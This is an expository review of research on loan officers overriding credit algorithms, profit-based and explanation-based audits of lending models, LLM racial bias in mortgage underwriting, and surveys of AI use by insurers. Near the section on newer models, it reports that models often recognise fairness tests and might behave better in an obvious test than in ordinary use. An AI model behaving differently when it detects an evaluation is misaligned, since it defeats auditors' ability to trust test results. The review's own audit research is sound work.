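A default rate is also a poor measure of whether an officer improves on the algorithm. Suppose Li's 100 loans produce 4 defaults where the algorithm predicted 3, while Wang's 100 produce 8 where it predicted 12. Wang has chosen better among risky borrowers, but her default rate is twice as high. Comparing each officer's defaults with the algorithm's predictions for the same loans would show her better judgment.

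### Profit on terms that nobody offered

The estimate of hypothetical profit can determine whether an officer's override appears to have raised or lowered profit. In the paper's example, the borrower drew 100,000 yuan, which the algorithm's limit would have covered in full. If he needed that amount regardless of his limit, the company would have made about 6,982 yuan at the algorithm's rate. The officer's lower rate would then have cost the company 1,049 yuan, whereas by the study's estimate she added 2,442 yuan.

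Chen and colleagues defend their assumption by noting that each extra yuan of credit limit went with about 0.90 yuan of extra borrowing. But officers may give higher limits to people who already plan to borrow more. When the researchers assumed instead that borrowers wanted a fixed amount, only six of the twelve features still had statistically significant effects.

Miao Liu, whose earlier study compared a model with Chinese loan officers, raises a different objection in a discussion that shares the paper's title, *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Liu, 2026). Liu is most troubled by the assumption that borrowers would have defaulted in the same way on the algorithm's terms. Suppose the algorithm recommends 50,000 yuan, the officer lends 100,000, and the borrower repays 60,000 before running out of money. The method assumes that he would have repaid the same 60% of a 50,000 yuan loan, or 30,000.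 Ignoring interest, the officer's terms lose 40,000 yuan and the algorithm's lose 20,000, so the override seems to cost 20,000. If the borrower could have repaid the smaller loan in full, the override actually cost 40,000.

The same assumption is harder to defend for applicants the algorithm would have refused. In the study's hypothetical case, the company lends the money to someone else, but the formulas still apply the original applicant's repayment record to that other loan. If an officer approves an applicant the algorithm would have refused and he defaults, the formulas count the other loan as a default too. This could hide much of the cost of bad overrides, since 61% of the loans went to people the algorithm had advised refusing.

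About 16% of the loans became seriously late, which the company defines as more than ten days. Chen and colleagues got similar results when they excluded these loans, but doing so also removes the cases in which a larger loan might have caused the late payment.

The company has no records of applicants whom its officers refused, because Chinese privacy rules forbid it to keep them. Chen and colleagues argue that this matters little. If officers rarely refuse people the algorithm approves, nearly all the missing applicants are people whom both refused, so the officer did not change the outcome. Liu accepts this for the average contribution but not for the comparisons between loans. An officer may approve a doubtful applicant only when the family's support looks especially strong, so the approved loans would make soft information look more valuable than it is. Liu suggests that the company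 report how often officers refused applicants the algorithm had approved. A share below 5% would be a minor concern, but 20% to 30% would call for stronger caveats.

Profit at this lender also depends on how it collects debts. Its staff may contact a late borrower's relatives and business associates to shame the borrower into paying. Chen and colleagues note that China does not allow personal bankruptcy, and that the company generally recovers at least the principal. Large loans to doubtful borrowers would be less profitable for a lender without these collection methods. A loan recovered by shaming the borrower also counts as a success in the profit figure.

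The average gain of 0.21% is too small, and depends too heavily on these assumptions, to show that human review is profitable at this company. The evidence of harm from personal ties, distant staff and targets is stronger, because the harm appeared under all three alternative profit calculations that Chen and colleagues tried.

### A randomised test of discretion

Costello, Down and Mehta (2020), in *Machine plus man*, avoided the need for hypothetical profits by running an experiment on trade credit, in which a supplier delivers goods and lets the customer pay later. The suppliers used a platform, Credit2B, whose algorithm scored each customer and recommended a credit limit. Half of the suppliers, chosen at random, got a slider that let them adjust the limit to reflect their own knowledge. Those suppliers then saw a larger fall in their customers' credit risk and a larger rise in sales orders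 than the other suppliers did.

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, describes the experiment in detail, which covered 428 suppliers and close to 500,000 customers. After the slider appeared, the suppliers who had it moved 18 percentage points further from the recommended limits than the others did. They made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, and did not lend more in total. Late payment fell by 13% more than in the control group.

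The improvement came from private firms with no social media accounts, about which the algorithm probably had the least information. The slider made no clear difference to payments by listed companies or by private firms with social media accounts. Customers with many suppliers competing for their business paid less reliably when their supplier had the slider. Because orders rose, Costello and colleagues suggest that suppliers may have accepted more risk to win sales. If so, an override that looks like a mistake when judged by defaults could have been a sensible commercial decision.

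Suppliers in both groups could depart from the recommendations to some extent, so the experiment compared more discretion with less and had no fully automated group. It also tracked payments for only two months after the month the slider was introduced. The platform did not save the slider adjustments, so the researchers had to infer them from the amounts lent.

It is also unclear whether soft information explains the results. Sutherland (2020), in *Technology is changing lending*, notes that suppliers changed limits most for newer customers, whom they had had less time to learn about. Costello and colleagues say that suppliers investigate new customers closely, while the algorithm has few past transactions to learn from. Sutherland also considers whether the new on-screen control could explain the effect by making people pay more attention to credit limits.

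If attention explains part of the effect, a lender might get some of the benefit just by asking staff to think harder. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University that is consistent with this. Loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically.

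### How a weaker decision-maker can still help

None of this contradicts the auto-loan trial in which Jansen and colleagues found that an algorithm outperformed underwriters. The trial compared people and the algorithm working separately, whereas an officer who can override the algorithm starts from its answer.

A loan officer who would make more errors than an algorithm if she worked alone can still improve its decisions. Suppose the algorithm gets 100 of 1,000 decisions wrong and she would get 150 wrong. If she changes only 60 of the algorithm's decisions, correcting 40 errors and adding 20, the total falls to 80.

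The officers in Zhejiang could also learn something new in a half-hour meeting. Liu's earlier study found that loan officers combined recorded facts badly but were good at finding facts missing from the file. In both the auto-loan trial and the Zhejiang records, staff did worse with complicated borrowers and when they had a reason to approve more loans.

### What a firm would need to log

Before the reviewer can change the algorithm's recommendation, the firm has to save it, including the predicted risk, the suggested terms and the model version. The firm also needs to record the final decision, who made it and when, the reason, and any new fact with its source. It should log cases in which the reviewer agreed too, because otherwise it cannot tell how many of the algorithm's errors the reviewer missed. A supervisor might ask about the override rate, but that measures only how often staff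 disagree with the algorithm, not whether they are right.

Even a complete log lacks some outcomes. The table shows what a lender would have to add.

| Algorithm | Reviewer | What the lender observes | What it would need to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Approve | Profit or loss on the loan | What the money would have earned elsewhere |
| Approve | Refuse | No repayment record | Loans to a random few of these applicants |
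| Approve | Approve on different terms | Repayment on the reviewer's terms | The algorithm's terms for a random few |
| Refuse | Refuse | No repayment record | Nothing, because the reviewer changed nothing |

Overrides are easiest to judge when staff approve a loan that the algorithm refused. The alternative was not to lend, so the lender does not have to guess how the borrower would have repaid on other terms. The Zhejiang company could value 61% of its approved loans this way.

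The lender needs to approve a random sample of the applicants whom only the officer would refuse. If officers wanted to refuse 500 people the algorithm had approved, the lender could lend to 50 of them, chosen at random, and see how many repaid. It should leave out cases in which the officer had found fraud or evidence that the applicant could not afford the loan. The lender may see too few defaults to learn much from them, so it would be useful to record days late, principal repaid, recovery time and renewals, as Liu suggests.

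A small average benefit would still be hard to detect. If profits varied between loans as much as the officers' contributions did in Zhejiang, a lender would need roughly 13,600 loans in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.21%. That is nearly every loan the company approved in 2024. Detecting an effect of one percentage point, about the size of the shared-origins effect, would take only about 600 loans in each group.

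These studies all concern credit, so they don't show whether insurance staff improve on an algorithm's decisions when they override it. A life insurer could check its underwriters' overrides more completely than a lender can, because death records can also cover the applicants it refused.

Insurance claims need a different method, because an insurer cannot randomly deny people the benefits their policies promise. The insurer could log every denial the algorithm recommends, including those an employee reverses, and send a random sample of both reversed and unreversed recommendations to independent experts for blind review.

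## What outside audits of lending models can show

A person who reviews applications one at a time will miss some of an algorithm's faults. If it charges women half a percentage point too much, each woman's loan will still look reasonable, and the fault will appear only when somebody compares thousands of loans. Regulators and researchers can make such comparisons from outside, but they usually know far less about the algorithm than the lender does.

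### What a regulator should ask to see

*Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) models a lender and a regulator with different aims. The lender wants to predict repayment as accurately as possible. The regulator also has other goals, such as smaller differences between racial groups or loans that will hold up in a recession. The lender's algorithm may combine hundreds of facts in ways nobody could describe in full, so the regulator sees only a simplified account of it, called an explanation.

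In the model, an explanation is a linear regression of the algorithm's predictions on a few facts about the applicant. It might show that a past default raises predicted risk by an average of 10 percentage points. The regulator can require particular values for these averages, and the lender then picks the most accurate algorithm that complies.

One of their examples concerns home-equity credit lines, which let people borrow against their houses. Having one suggests lower risk in normal years but higher risk in a recession. Suppose the lender's algorithm uses only two facts, whether an applicant has a credit line and whether they have defaulted before, while the regulator worries about a recession and can follow only one fact. The table uses invented numbers to show how many points each fact would add to an applicant's predicted risk.

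| Policy | Past default | Home-equity credit line |
|---|---|---|
| What the regulator wants | +10 | +4 |
| No regulation | +10 | −2 |
| Simple algorithms only | +10 | 0 |
| Complex algorithm, general explanation | +10 | −2 |
| Complex algorithm, targeted explanation | +10 | +4 |

A regulator that allows only simple algorithms has complete control, but the lender in this example then has to ignore the credit line, and in practice a lender would have to ignore hundreds of useful facts. A general explanation covers whatever accounts for most of the variation in the predictions, which here is past default. It is accurate but useless, because the regulator and the lender already agree about past defaults. A targeted explanation covers the credit line, which they disagree about, and leaves the lender free to use everything else as it likes.

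Let *L* be the lender's preferred prediction for an applicant and *R* the regulator's. Blattner and colleagues prove that the regulator does better with a complex algorithm and an explanation than with a simple algorithm if and only if

average of [(*L* − *R*) − best summary of (*L* − *R*)]² < average of [*R* − best summary of *R*]²

where a summary is a linear formula that uses only the few facts the regulator can follow. The left side measures the part of the disagreement that the explanation misses. The right side measures the part of the regulator's ideal algorithm that a simple one cannot reproduce. A regulator should therefore allow complexity when the disagreement is easier to summarise than the ideal algorithm.

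A targeted explanation uses the facts that minimize the left side, so in this model it always does at least as well as a general one. If the regulator wants smaller gaps between groups, the targeted explanation uses the facts that best predict an applicant's group, even if other facts predict repayment better.

Simple algorithms can also create disagreements between a lender and its regulator. Suppose the regulator cares most about rural applicants but agrees with the lender about how risky each applicant is. A flexible algorithm can predict well for everyone, so there is no conflict. But a lender that could use only a few facts about each applicant would fit its algorithm to its typical customers, who might live in cities, and its predictions for rural applicants would be less accurate.

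### A trial on credit files

Blattner and colleagues tested these policies on the credit files of about 300,000 people in the United States who opened a credit card in 2012. The lender's algorithm used 518 variables to predict default within 24 months. It consisted of boosted trees, a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. Simple algorithms and explanations could use five variables. The researchers inferred who belonged to a minority from names and addresses.

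The table shows the results on files kept out of training, with the lender approving everyone whose predicted chance of repayment was at least 85%. The gaps are the majority's figure minus the minority's, in percentage points. The last column is calculated from the reported prediction errors.

| Policy | Gap in approvals | Gap in average predicted repayment | Variation in repayment explained |
|---|---|---|---|
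| No regulation | 4.5 | 10.1 | 28% |
| Simple algorithm, set by the regulator | 1.0 | 3.5 | 12% |
| General explanation | 0.9 | 4.6 | 21% |
| Targeted explanation | 0.0 | 4.0 | 21% |

The targeted explanation almost eliminated the gap in approvals. It relied on facts such as a borrower's average credit card limit, while the general explanation relied more on past missed payments. The simple algorithm had a slightly smaller gap in average predictions, but it predicted repayment so much worse that both the lender and the regulator would prefer the targeted explanation.

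Blattner and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as small, which seems to understate it. In the same data, a commercial credit score explained 21% of the variation by itself, so the constraint erased the lender's whole advantage over a rival that simply bought that score. They also define "simple" strictly. A linear regression on all 518 variables explained 26%, almost as much as the boosted trees, so most of the simple algorithm's disadvantage came from using only five variables. But a regulator would struggle to follow 518 weights.

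In another test, the regulator cared only about a recession. The data included an additional 50,000 people whose card applications had been refused, all of whom were assumed to repay in good times and default in bad ones. Both types of explanation made predictions for the recession more accurate, but the targeted one was barely better than the general one, because similar facts predicted both ordinary defaults and membership of the vulnerable group. Approvals changed little. Without regulation, the lender approved 64.8% of the people who would default in the recession, compared with 63.5% under the targeted explanation.

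### The limits of explanations

The regulator in this model has large advantages, since she knows exactly where she and the lender disagree and knows the data as well as the lender does. An explanation targeted at racial gaps will not help her with a harm she has not thought of, such as poor predictions for recent immigrants.

The lender in the model also wants only accuracy. A lender with worse motives could comply with the explanation and misbehave in the part of the algorithm that the explanation doesn't cover. For example, an algorithm could penalise low credit limits in one city and reward them in another, so that the reported average effect is zero. The regulator also has to be sure that the explanation describes the algorithm the lender actually uses. The proofs assume linear explanations and squared errors, and the trial involved no real regulator or lender.

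The difference between general and targeted explanations also matters for human review. Firms can use software such as SHAP to estimate how much each fact contributed to a prediction. A reviewer who sees only the five largest contributions to a refusal will usually see facts that everyone agrees are important, such as missed payments. If the model's fault is a small, unjustified penalty for living in a certain area, she may never see it.

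Instead of examining the algorithm, a regulator can wait for the results and fine lenders whose decisions turn out badly. Blattner and colleagues point out that this is slow, and that a regulator may find it hard to distinguish bad choices from bad luck. But an auditor can study results without knowing how the algorithm works, which is a great advantage.

### Comparing profits between groups

*A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination* (Coots, Nyarko and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to 79,251 three-year personal loans from a large American online platform. The platform fully automated its decisions on approvals and interest rates. An auditor needs only the payments on each loan and an estimate of each borrower's race and gender to run the basic test.

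Suppose a lender's algorithm predicts that 5% of borrowers in each of two groups will default and repay nothing. The lender charges both groups 13.7% on one-year loans, so it expects to earn 8%. If 7% of the second group actually default, it earns only 5.7% on their loans. It would have had to charge them 16.1% to earn 8%, so they paid less than their risk justified. Lower profit on a group's loans therefore suggests that the lender treated that group more favourably.

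Default rates would be a poorer guide than profit. A lender might approve everyone with a default risk below 10%, whatever their group. If most approved applicants in one group had a 2% risk and most in another had an 8% risk, the second group would default more often even though the lender applied the same rule to both. Profit largely avoids this problem because the interest rate should already account for the difference in risk.

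The platform's loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7% a year, while those to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers earned between 8.3% and 8.8%. Loans to men earned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%. Coots and colleagues conclude that the platform favoured Black borrowers and men. For Black borrowers, this means that their interest rates were low relative to how often they defaulted, not that the rates themselves were low.

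The lower profits on loans to Black borrowers and men were probably not deliberate. The platform aimed for lower returns on safer loans, but its profit targets for these groups were among the highest, and it lost a larger share of the money it lent them. The lower profits also don't seem to result from these borrowers comparing more offers and accepting only good ones. The same pattern appeared when Coots and colleagues estimated what would have happened if every approved applicant had accepted the loan they first requested.

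They trace the differences to miscalibration, meaning that predicted default rates did not match actual ones. The platform kept its risk score secret, so they trained a substitute on the same variables, without race or gender. The substitute underestimated defaults among Black borrowers and slightly overestimated them among women. At the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women slightly less often than men, which suggests that the platform's score had the same fault.

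Including race and gender in the substitute corrected the predictions, although American law forbids lenders to use them this way. Coots and colleagues estimate that the corrected score would lower approvals by about 3 percentage points for Black applicants and raise them by 1.5 points for women. It would also raise the average interest rate for Black borrowers by 0.8 points. An auditor would therefore prefer the existing algorithm when comparing approval rates but the corrected one when comparing profits.

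### Where the profit test could mislead

The test covers only people who received loans. As Coots and colleagues point out, a lender that refused minority applicants at random but offered fair terms to the rest would pass.

The platform also had to infer race from surnames and addresses, and gender from first names. Random mistakes would tend to make differences between groups look smaller. But some people are easier to classify than others, such as those who live in neighbourhoods where nearly everyone belongs to one group. If these people repay differently from other members of their group, the estimated differences could be too large or too small.

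A more serious worry is that the platform made the loans in 2019, so borrowers were repaying them during the Covid-19 pandemic. If the pandemic hit Black borrowers' incomes harder, their loans could have earned less even if the platform had judged their risk correctly in 2019. Comparing default rates at the same interest rate doesn't solve this, because it uses the same loans. Coots and colleagues cite other research that found similar miscalibration in consumer credit scores, which makes the pandemic a less likely explanation. Repeating the test on loans from other years would be more convincing.

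### When accuracy widens the gap

A more accurate algorithm can reduce defaults and still make approvals less equal between groups. Suppose two groups of 500 people, A and B, apply to the bank from the earlier example, which earns $300 on each repaid loan and loses $2,700 on each default. The bank replaces its old algorithm with one that also uses records of unpaid utility bills, which are more common in group B. Each algorithm approves 600 of the 1,000 applicants.

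| Algorithm | Group A approved | Group A defaults | Group B approved | Group B defaults | Total defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 300 | 18 | 300 | 30 | 48 |
| New | 360 | 21 | 240 | 14 | 35 |

Defaults fall by more than a quarter, and the bank's profit rises from $36,000 to $75,000. But the approval rates, which were 60% for both groups, are now 72% for group A and 48% for group B. If the 240 people now approved in group B were all among the 300 approved before, the new algorithm refuses the other 60, of whom 44 would have repaid.

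The two kinds of audit also disagree about this change. Under the old algorithm, the bank made $120 on each loan to group A and nothing on loans to group B, so the algorithm would fail a profit test for favouring B. The new algorithm passes the profit test, because the bank makes $125 on each loan to either group, but it introduces the gap in approvals. The disagreement is about what the bank owes to each group, so more data would not resolve it.

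Blattner and colleagues cite research by Andreas Fuster and others as a warning that algorithmic underwriting can reduce approvals for disadvantaged groups. They also cite an earlier paper by Blattner and Nelson, *How Costly is Noise?*, which links algorithmic underwriting to differences between groups in how well lenders allocate credit.

A noisy or nearly empty credit file can harm people even if the algorithm makes the best possible use of it. Suppose that in each of two groups, half the people have a 4% risk of default and half have a 20% risk. Group A's files distinguish them, so the bank approves the safer half. Group B's files contain nothing useful, so the algorithm predicts the group's average risk, 12%, for everyone. The bank breaks even at 10%, so it refuses them all, including the safe applicants it would have approved with better information. An auditor would miss this with a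 calibration test, because the 12% prediction is correct on average, and couldn't run a profit test on group B, because it has no loans.

Real files have gaps of this kind. In the data that Blattner and colleagues used, the amount overdue on credit cards 17 months earlier was missing for about 31% of Black and Hispanic cardholders, compared with 19% of all cardholders. A human reviewer might help by asking for bank statements or rent receipts.

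Evidence from American mortgages is mixed. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, report that automated systems that do not use race approve minority applicants less often than White ones. Differences in recorded risk explain most of the racial gap in lenders' refusals, and risk factors the researchers could not observe directly explain at least some of the remaining one or two percentage points. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market*, which compares minority borrowers with otherwise identical White ones, links automated underwriting to smaller gaps in access to loans but slightly larger gaps in cost. Automation may not be the cause of these associations, because lenders that rely more on it may differ in other ways.

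### The 2024 mortgage test of language models

An outsider can test a commercial language model without a lender's help by sending it loan applications that are identical except for one detail. Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) did this in April 2024 for *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, using models that newer ones have since replaced. They took 1,000 real American mortgage applications from 2022 and wrote six versions of each, one for every combination of race (Black or White) and credit score (640, 715 or 790). They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate.

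GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for White applicants with the same file, about the same effect as a 120-point drop in credit score. It also suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher for Black applicants. The gaps were larger for weaker applicants. At a credit score of 654, the difference in rates would cost a Black borrower with an average-sized loan about $35,700 over 30 years.

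Bowen and colleagues then added a sentence before each question telling the model to use no bias. The gap in approvals disappeared, and the gap in interest rates fell by about 60%, to 0.14 points. An instruction to comply with fair-lending law removed only about 70% of the gap in approvals and 30% of the gap in rates.

Few lenders would tell a model the applicant's race, so the researchers also tried indirect signals. Names that most people associate with Black Americans reduced approvals by 1.3 points and raised rates by 0.10 points, compared with names associated with White Americans. Naming the city with the state's largest Black population share, instead of the one with the smallest, raised rates by 0.06 points. When the researchers stated the applicant's race to eight models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, all eight suggested higher rates for Black applicants, but not all approved them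 less often.

It is less clear how well GPT-4 Turbo's recommendations matched real underwriting. The July 2024 version of *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* reported that the recommendations agreed with lenders' decisions on 92.3% of applications. But lenders had approved about 92% of the applications, so a model that approved every one would have agreed almost as often. The interest rates GPT-4 Turbo suggested without knowing applicants' race are better evidence, because they correlated strongly with the rates lenders charged.

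Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, argue that an instruction may hide a model's bias without removing it. They studied open models, whose internal calculations researchers can inspect, and altered those calculations directly. This reduced the gap in loan terms by a third on average and by 70% in the worst cases. The average reduction was smaller than the one Bowen and colleagues got for interest rates with a one-sentence instruction, but the two studies used different models and questions, and Cook and Kazinnik's models dated from 2024 or earlier. Their concern about instructions is still reasonable, because an instruction that works with one set of questions may fail with another.

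### Tests on newer models

Results for language models go out of date quickly. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared how fourteen models screened job applications. The only one from 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo, favoured White applicants by 2.1 percentage points. Every model from 2024 or later either showed no gap or favoured Black applicants by up to 3 points. Yet models of about the same age penalised Black applicants in the mortgage test, so a good result in hiring is weak evidence that a model will be fair in lending.

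In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) gave five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, invented files for loans, jobs and emergency medical care, using names to signal race and gender. The models rated each applicant from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision, or ranked four applicants. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a statistically significant difference after a correction for the number of comparisons. In lending, the results rule out all but a very small racial gap in ratings, but they do not rule out a small penalty when models rank applicants side by side.

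This result is encouraging, but the study did not repeat the 2024 test. Vohra and Ravikiran never stated an applicant's race or asked for an interest rate, where the earlier test found the most consistent gaps. They also used only twelve basic loan files.

The most useful finding for auditors is that newer models can often recognise a test. When the same file appeared four times under different names, the models ranked all four equally. Asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. When the files also differed in quality, they described it that way only 2% of the time. A model might behave well in an obvious test and differently in ordinary use, so an auditor should make test files look like ordinary applications.

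The order of the files also mattered, with applicants listed first gaining about a tenth of a place in the rankings, an effect at least comparable to any difference between groups. A lender that used a language model to compare applicants would therefore need to test its own instructions and file layout, and test again whenever it changed the instructions, the layout or the model.

### Applying these tests to insurance

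An auditor could adapt the profit test to insurance by comparing claims with premiums. If an insurer pays out $700,000 for every $1 million in premiums from one group and $600,000 from another, the second group may be paying too much for its risk. A few very large claims could produce the same difference by chance, and in life insurance the auditor might wait decades for an answer.

Wrongful denials could also hide unfair treatment. Suppose an insurer owes $700,000 in claims to each of two groups of policyholders. It charges group A $1 million in premiums and pays that group's claims in full. It wrongly denies a tenth of what it owes group B, paying $630,000, and an algorithm trained on those payments sets group B's premiums at $900,000. The insurer pays out 70% of premiums in both groups, so the test shows no problem even though group B received $70,000 less than its policies promised.

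Tests with otherwise identical files work better for insurance claims than for lending. In lending, an address may help predict risk, so an auditor has to judge whether a difference in treatment is justified. But whether a policy covers a burst pipe doesn't depend on the claimant's name. An auditor could submit copies of closed claims to the insurer's algorithm in a test environment, changing only the name, and treat any consistent difference in the amount owed as an error. She would still need independent experts to find claims that the algorithm wrongly denies whatever the name.

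## Surveys of how banks and insurers govern their models

Regulators have mostly used questionnaires to learn what banks and insurers do in general, though an audit can reveal a good deal about one lender's model. A firm whose algorithm outperforms its staff can still have a person review each decision, use only models simple enough for people to follow, or automate decisions and monitor the results. Regulators can use the surveys to count firms that say they review each decision or monitor results, but the surveys are almost useless for finding firms that have chosen simpler models.

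### Who answered

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which American state regulators work together, has surveyed insurers one line of business at a time. The NAIC's *Life Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results* covers large life insurers, firms that sell many term policies, and some technology start-ups. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) summarises a later survey of health insurers. The states legally required insurers to answer both surveys, but agreed not to use the answers to judge whether a firm was obeying the law.

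The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey it ran with the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how British financial firms treat their customers. The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) asked insurers only about generative AI in its *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026).

| Survey | Date | Firms | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
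| US life insurers | May–June 2023 | 161 | 99% of the 163 firms required to answer |
| US health insurers | October 2024–January 2025 | 93 | Insurers with over $250 million in premiums or a large share of a state market |
| UK financial firms | Published November 2024 | 118 | 50 UK banks, 18 international banks, 19 insurers and 31 others |
| European insurers | 2025, published February 2026 | 347 | 25 countries |

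The Bank of England gives no response rate for its survey, so firms with more to report about AI may be overrepresented. This is less of a worry for the European sample because it is large. iason's *Regulatory/Supervisory Pills* (2026) cites an estimate that the firms in that sample collect 80% of the EU's insurance premiums.

### What firms use AI for

In the life survey, 76 of the 161 insurers (47%) said they used AI or machine learning as the survey defined it. The share rises to 58% if it includes insurers that planned to use it or were exploring it. Humphreys reports that this broader share was 92% for health insurers, 88% for car insurers and 70% for home insurers. Hilton reports in *NAIC survey* that most of the 193 car insurers used AI for claims, but only a minority used it for underwriting or setting rates.

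These percentages are not strictly comparable. The life and health surveys counted some standard regression models as AI, and the car and home surveys did not. But the difference in definitions can't explain why life insurers were behind car insurers, since the life survey had the wider definition. The surveys also took place at different times. InsuranceNewsNet's *State insurance regulator on pace of AI rules* reports that Humphreys, Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner, acknowledged that the timing skews the comparison.

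About 50 life insurers answered the questions about pricing and underwriting. For each task, they reported whether they were using, planning to use, or exploring the use of AI or machine learning. The table's last column counts models, including planned ones, that firms said need no human intervention when they run.

| Task | Firms answering yes | Firms with a model in use | Models described as automated |
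|---|---|---|---|
| Setting pricing assumptions | 27 of 50 | 21 | 5 of 47 |
| Assigning a risk class | 33 of 50 | 29 | 29 of 48 |
| Automated approval or denial | 35 of 49 | 29 | 29 of 54 |
| Input to a person's decision | 27 of 50 | 25 | 11 of 38 |

So in mid-2023, about 18% of the life insurers surveyed had a model in use for approving or denying applications automatically.

In Britain, 75% of firms used AI in 2024, up from 58% in 2022. Among insurers, 95% did. The most common purposes were improving internal processes, cybersecurity and detecting fraud. In continental Europe, 50% of non-life insurers and 24% of life insurers used AI somewhere in their business, including pricing, underwriting and claims, according to EIOPA's 2024 report on digitalisation. Use has probably grown since these figures were collected.

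### How much is fully automated

The Bank of England reports that 55% of AI uses involve some automated decision-making. Of those, 24% are semi-autonomous, meaning the system makes a range of decisions itself and people oversee the critical or ambiguous ones. Only 2% of all uses are fully autonomous.

The survey counted uses of AI, whatever their size, so its 2% figure for fully autonomous decisions is not the share of loan applications that algorithms decide alone. Operations and IT accounted for 22% of uses. A bank with 50 uses of AI might have one that approves credit cards without a person and 49 that sort emails or summarise documents. Only 2% of the bank's uses would then be fully autonomous, but that one use could cover every card application it received. Firms rated 62% of uses as low in importance and 16% as high. High-importance uses were most common in general insurance, retail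 banking, and risk and compliance.

In the American life survey, firms seem to have understood "automated" in different ways. The NAIC classed a model as input to a person's decision only if the person was able and obliged to decide independently and the firm had procedures to ensure that nobody adopted the recommendation by default. Yet firms described 11 of the 38 models in this category as automated. They may have meant that the model calculates a score without help and an underwriter then reads it. Firms could also have made the opposite mistake, in which case the survey would have missed some full automation.

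Both surveys may also miss the oldest form of automation. The NAIC's definition of AI excludes scorecards and tables of points, so a life insurer that uses such a table to accept applicants automatically could truthfully say it does not use AI.

Generative AI has so far had a smaller part in these decisions. About 65% of European insurers already use it, but most are still testing whether their ideas work. Nearly two-thirds of the uses they reported were internal, such as extracting data from medical reports or assisting underwriters (EIOPA, 2026). DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026) reports that only 84 of the 957 uses involved AI agents, which can act more autonomously, and most of those were at an early stage.

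### Automatic approval, human refusal

Many firms treat approvals and refusals differently. The health survey asked about prior authorisation, in which an insurer decides before treatment whether it will pay. Of the 76 companies that sell individual health plans, 52 were using, planning to use or exploring AI as part of approving requests, but only 9 as part of denying them.

When the NAIC asked life insurers "How much human intervention is involved?" in decisions based on AI, several said that their systems could approve applications but not decline them without human review. One had an underwriter review every application before declining it, though its programmes automated from under 10% to over 40% of decisions. Others sent people every application that the algorithm had not approved. But at least one insurer let its system both approve and deny applications that met set criteria, and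 another said that a person made every final decision. The NAIC printed each distinct answer once, so the answers show the range of practice but not how common each arrangement is.

Reviewing only refusals makes sense if the main aim is to protect applicants. It differs from the approach that worked in the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, where people took the cases the algorithm was uncertain about. Under the insurers' policy, people also review refusals the algorithm is confident about, and nobody reviews approvals it is uncertain about.

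The policy also doesn't stop the algorithm from influencing refusals. Suppose an insurer's software approves 800 of 1,000 treatment requests and sends the other 200 to a nurse. The nurse knows that the software did not approve the requests she reviews, and this may make her more willing to deny them, even though the insurer can say that AI denies nothing.

### Choosing simpler models

A firm might avoid complex models so that its staff can understand and challenge the results. The surveys record which kinds of model firms use, but not whether they rejected a more accurate one for this reason. An insurer that deliberately went back to a table of points would look the same in the NAIC's figures as one that never considered AI. Of the 85 life insurers not yet using AI, 48 said they had no compelling business reason to use it, which was the most common explanation. Firms could choose more than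 one answer, and 26 said the risk did not suit their strategy.

The models in use suggest that firms do not usually respond by choosing simple ones. In Britain, the most common type was gradient boosting, the method behind boosted trees, at 32% of uses. American life insurers reported using 35 ensembles, a group of methods that includes boosting and random forests, for automated approval or denial. They reported only 2 ensembles for setting pricing assumptions, where most of the other models were forms of regression.

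Life insurers also did not favour simpler models when an underwriter had to use the output. Ensembles made up 25 of the 38 models that fed into a person's decision on an application, about the same share as among models that approved or denied applications automatically (35 of 54). Actuaries who set pricing assumptions have a different task, estimating death rates for whole groups of customers, and may prefer regression because they have always used it.

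### Monitoring after automation

The health survey had the most direct questions about checks on results. When asked "Does your company conduct audits on its AI/ML models?", 59 insurers said yes and 25 said no. Only about eight firms in this part of the survey were still planning or exploring AI, so not yet using AI cannot explain all 25 negative answers. Among those that answered each question, 63 tested for bias in the algorithm's results and 21 did not, and 63 tested for drift (a decline in performance as conditions change) and 25 did not. A larger share of health insurers, nearly 92%, said they had principles for governing AI that followed the regulators' own, according to the NAIC.

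A "yes" to any of these questions could mean anything from an annual report to a careful experiment. The life insurers' written answers are more informative. One company lets some applicants skip medical tests if a model rates them healthy enough, but still puts a random sample of them through full underwriting. Another orders doctors' reports for a random sample of policies.

Suppose a model lets 10,000 applicants skip a blood test, and the insurer tests 500 of them anyway. If 15 of the 500 belong in a worse risk class, the insurer can estimate that about 300 of the 10,000 do, although chance alone means the true figure could be between about 170 and 490. Testing a sample costs far less than testing everyone and avoids a long wait for death claims, but it measures the model against full underwriting rather than against deaths.

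Other answers were much less reassuring. One insurer, asked how it monitored results, wrote only "Manually". Another said its vendor was responsible for monitoring and testing the process the insurer used for prescription histories.

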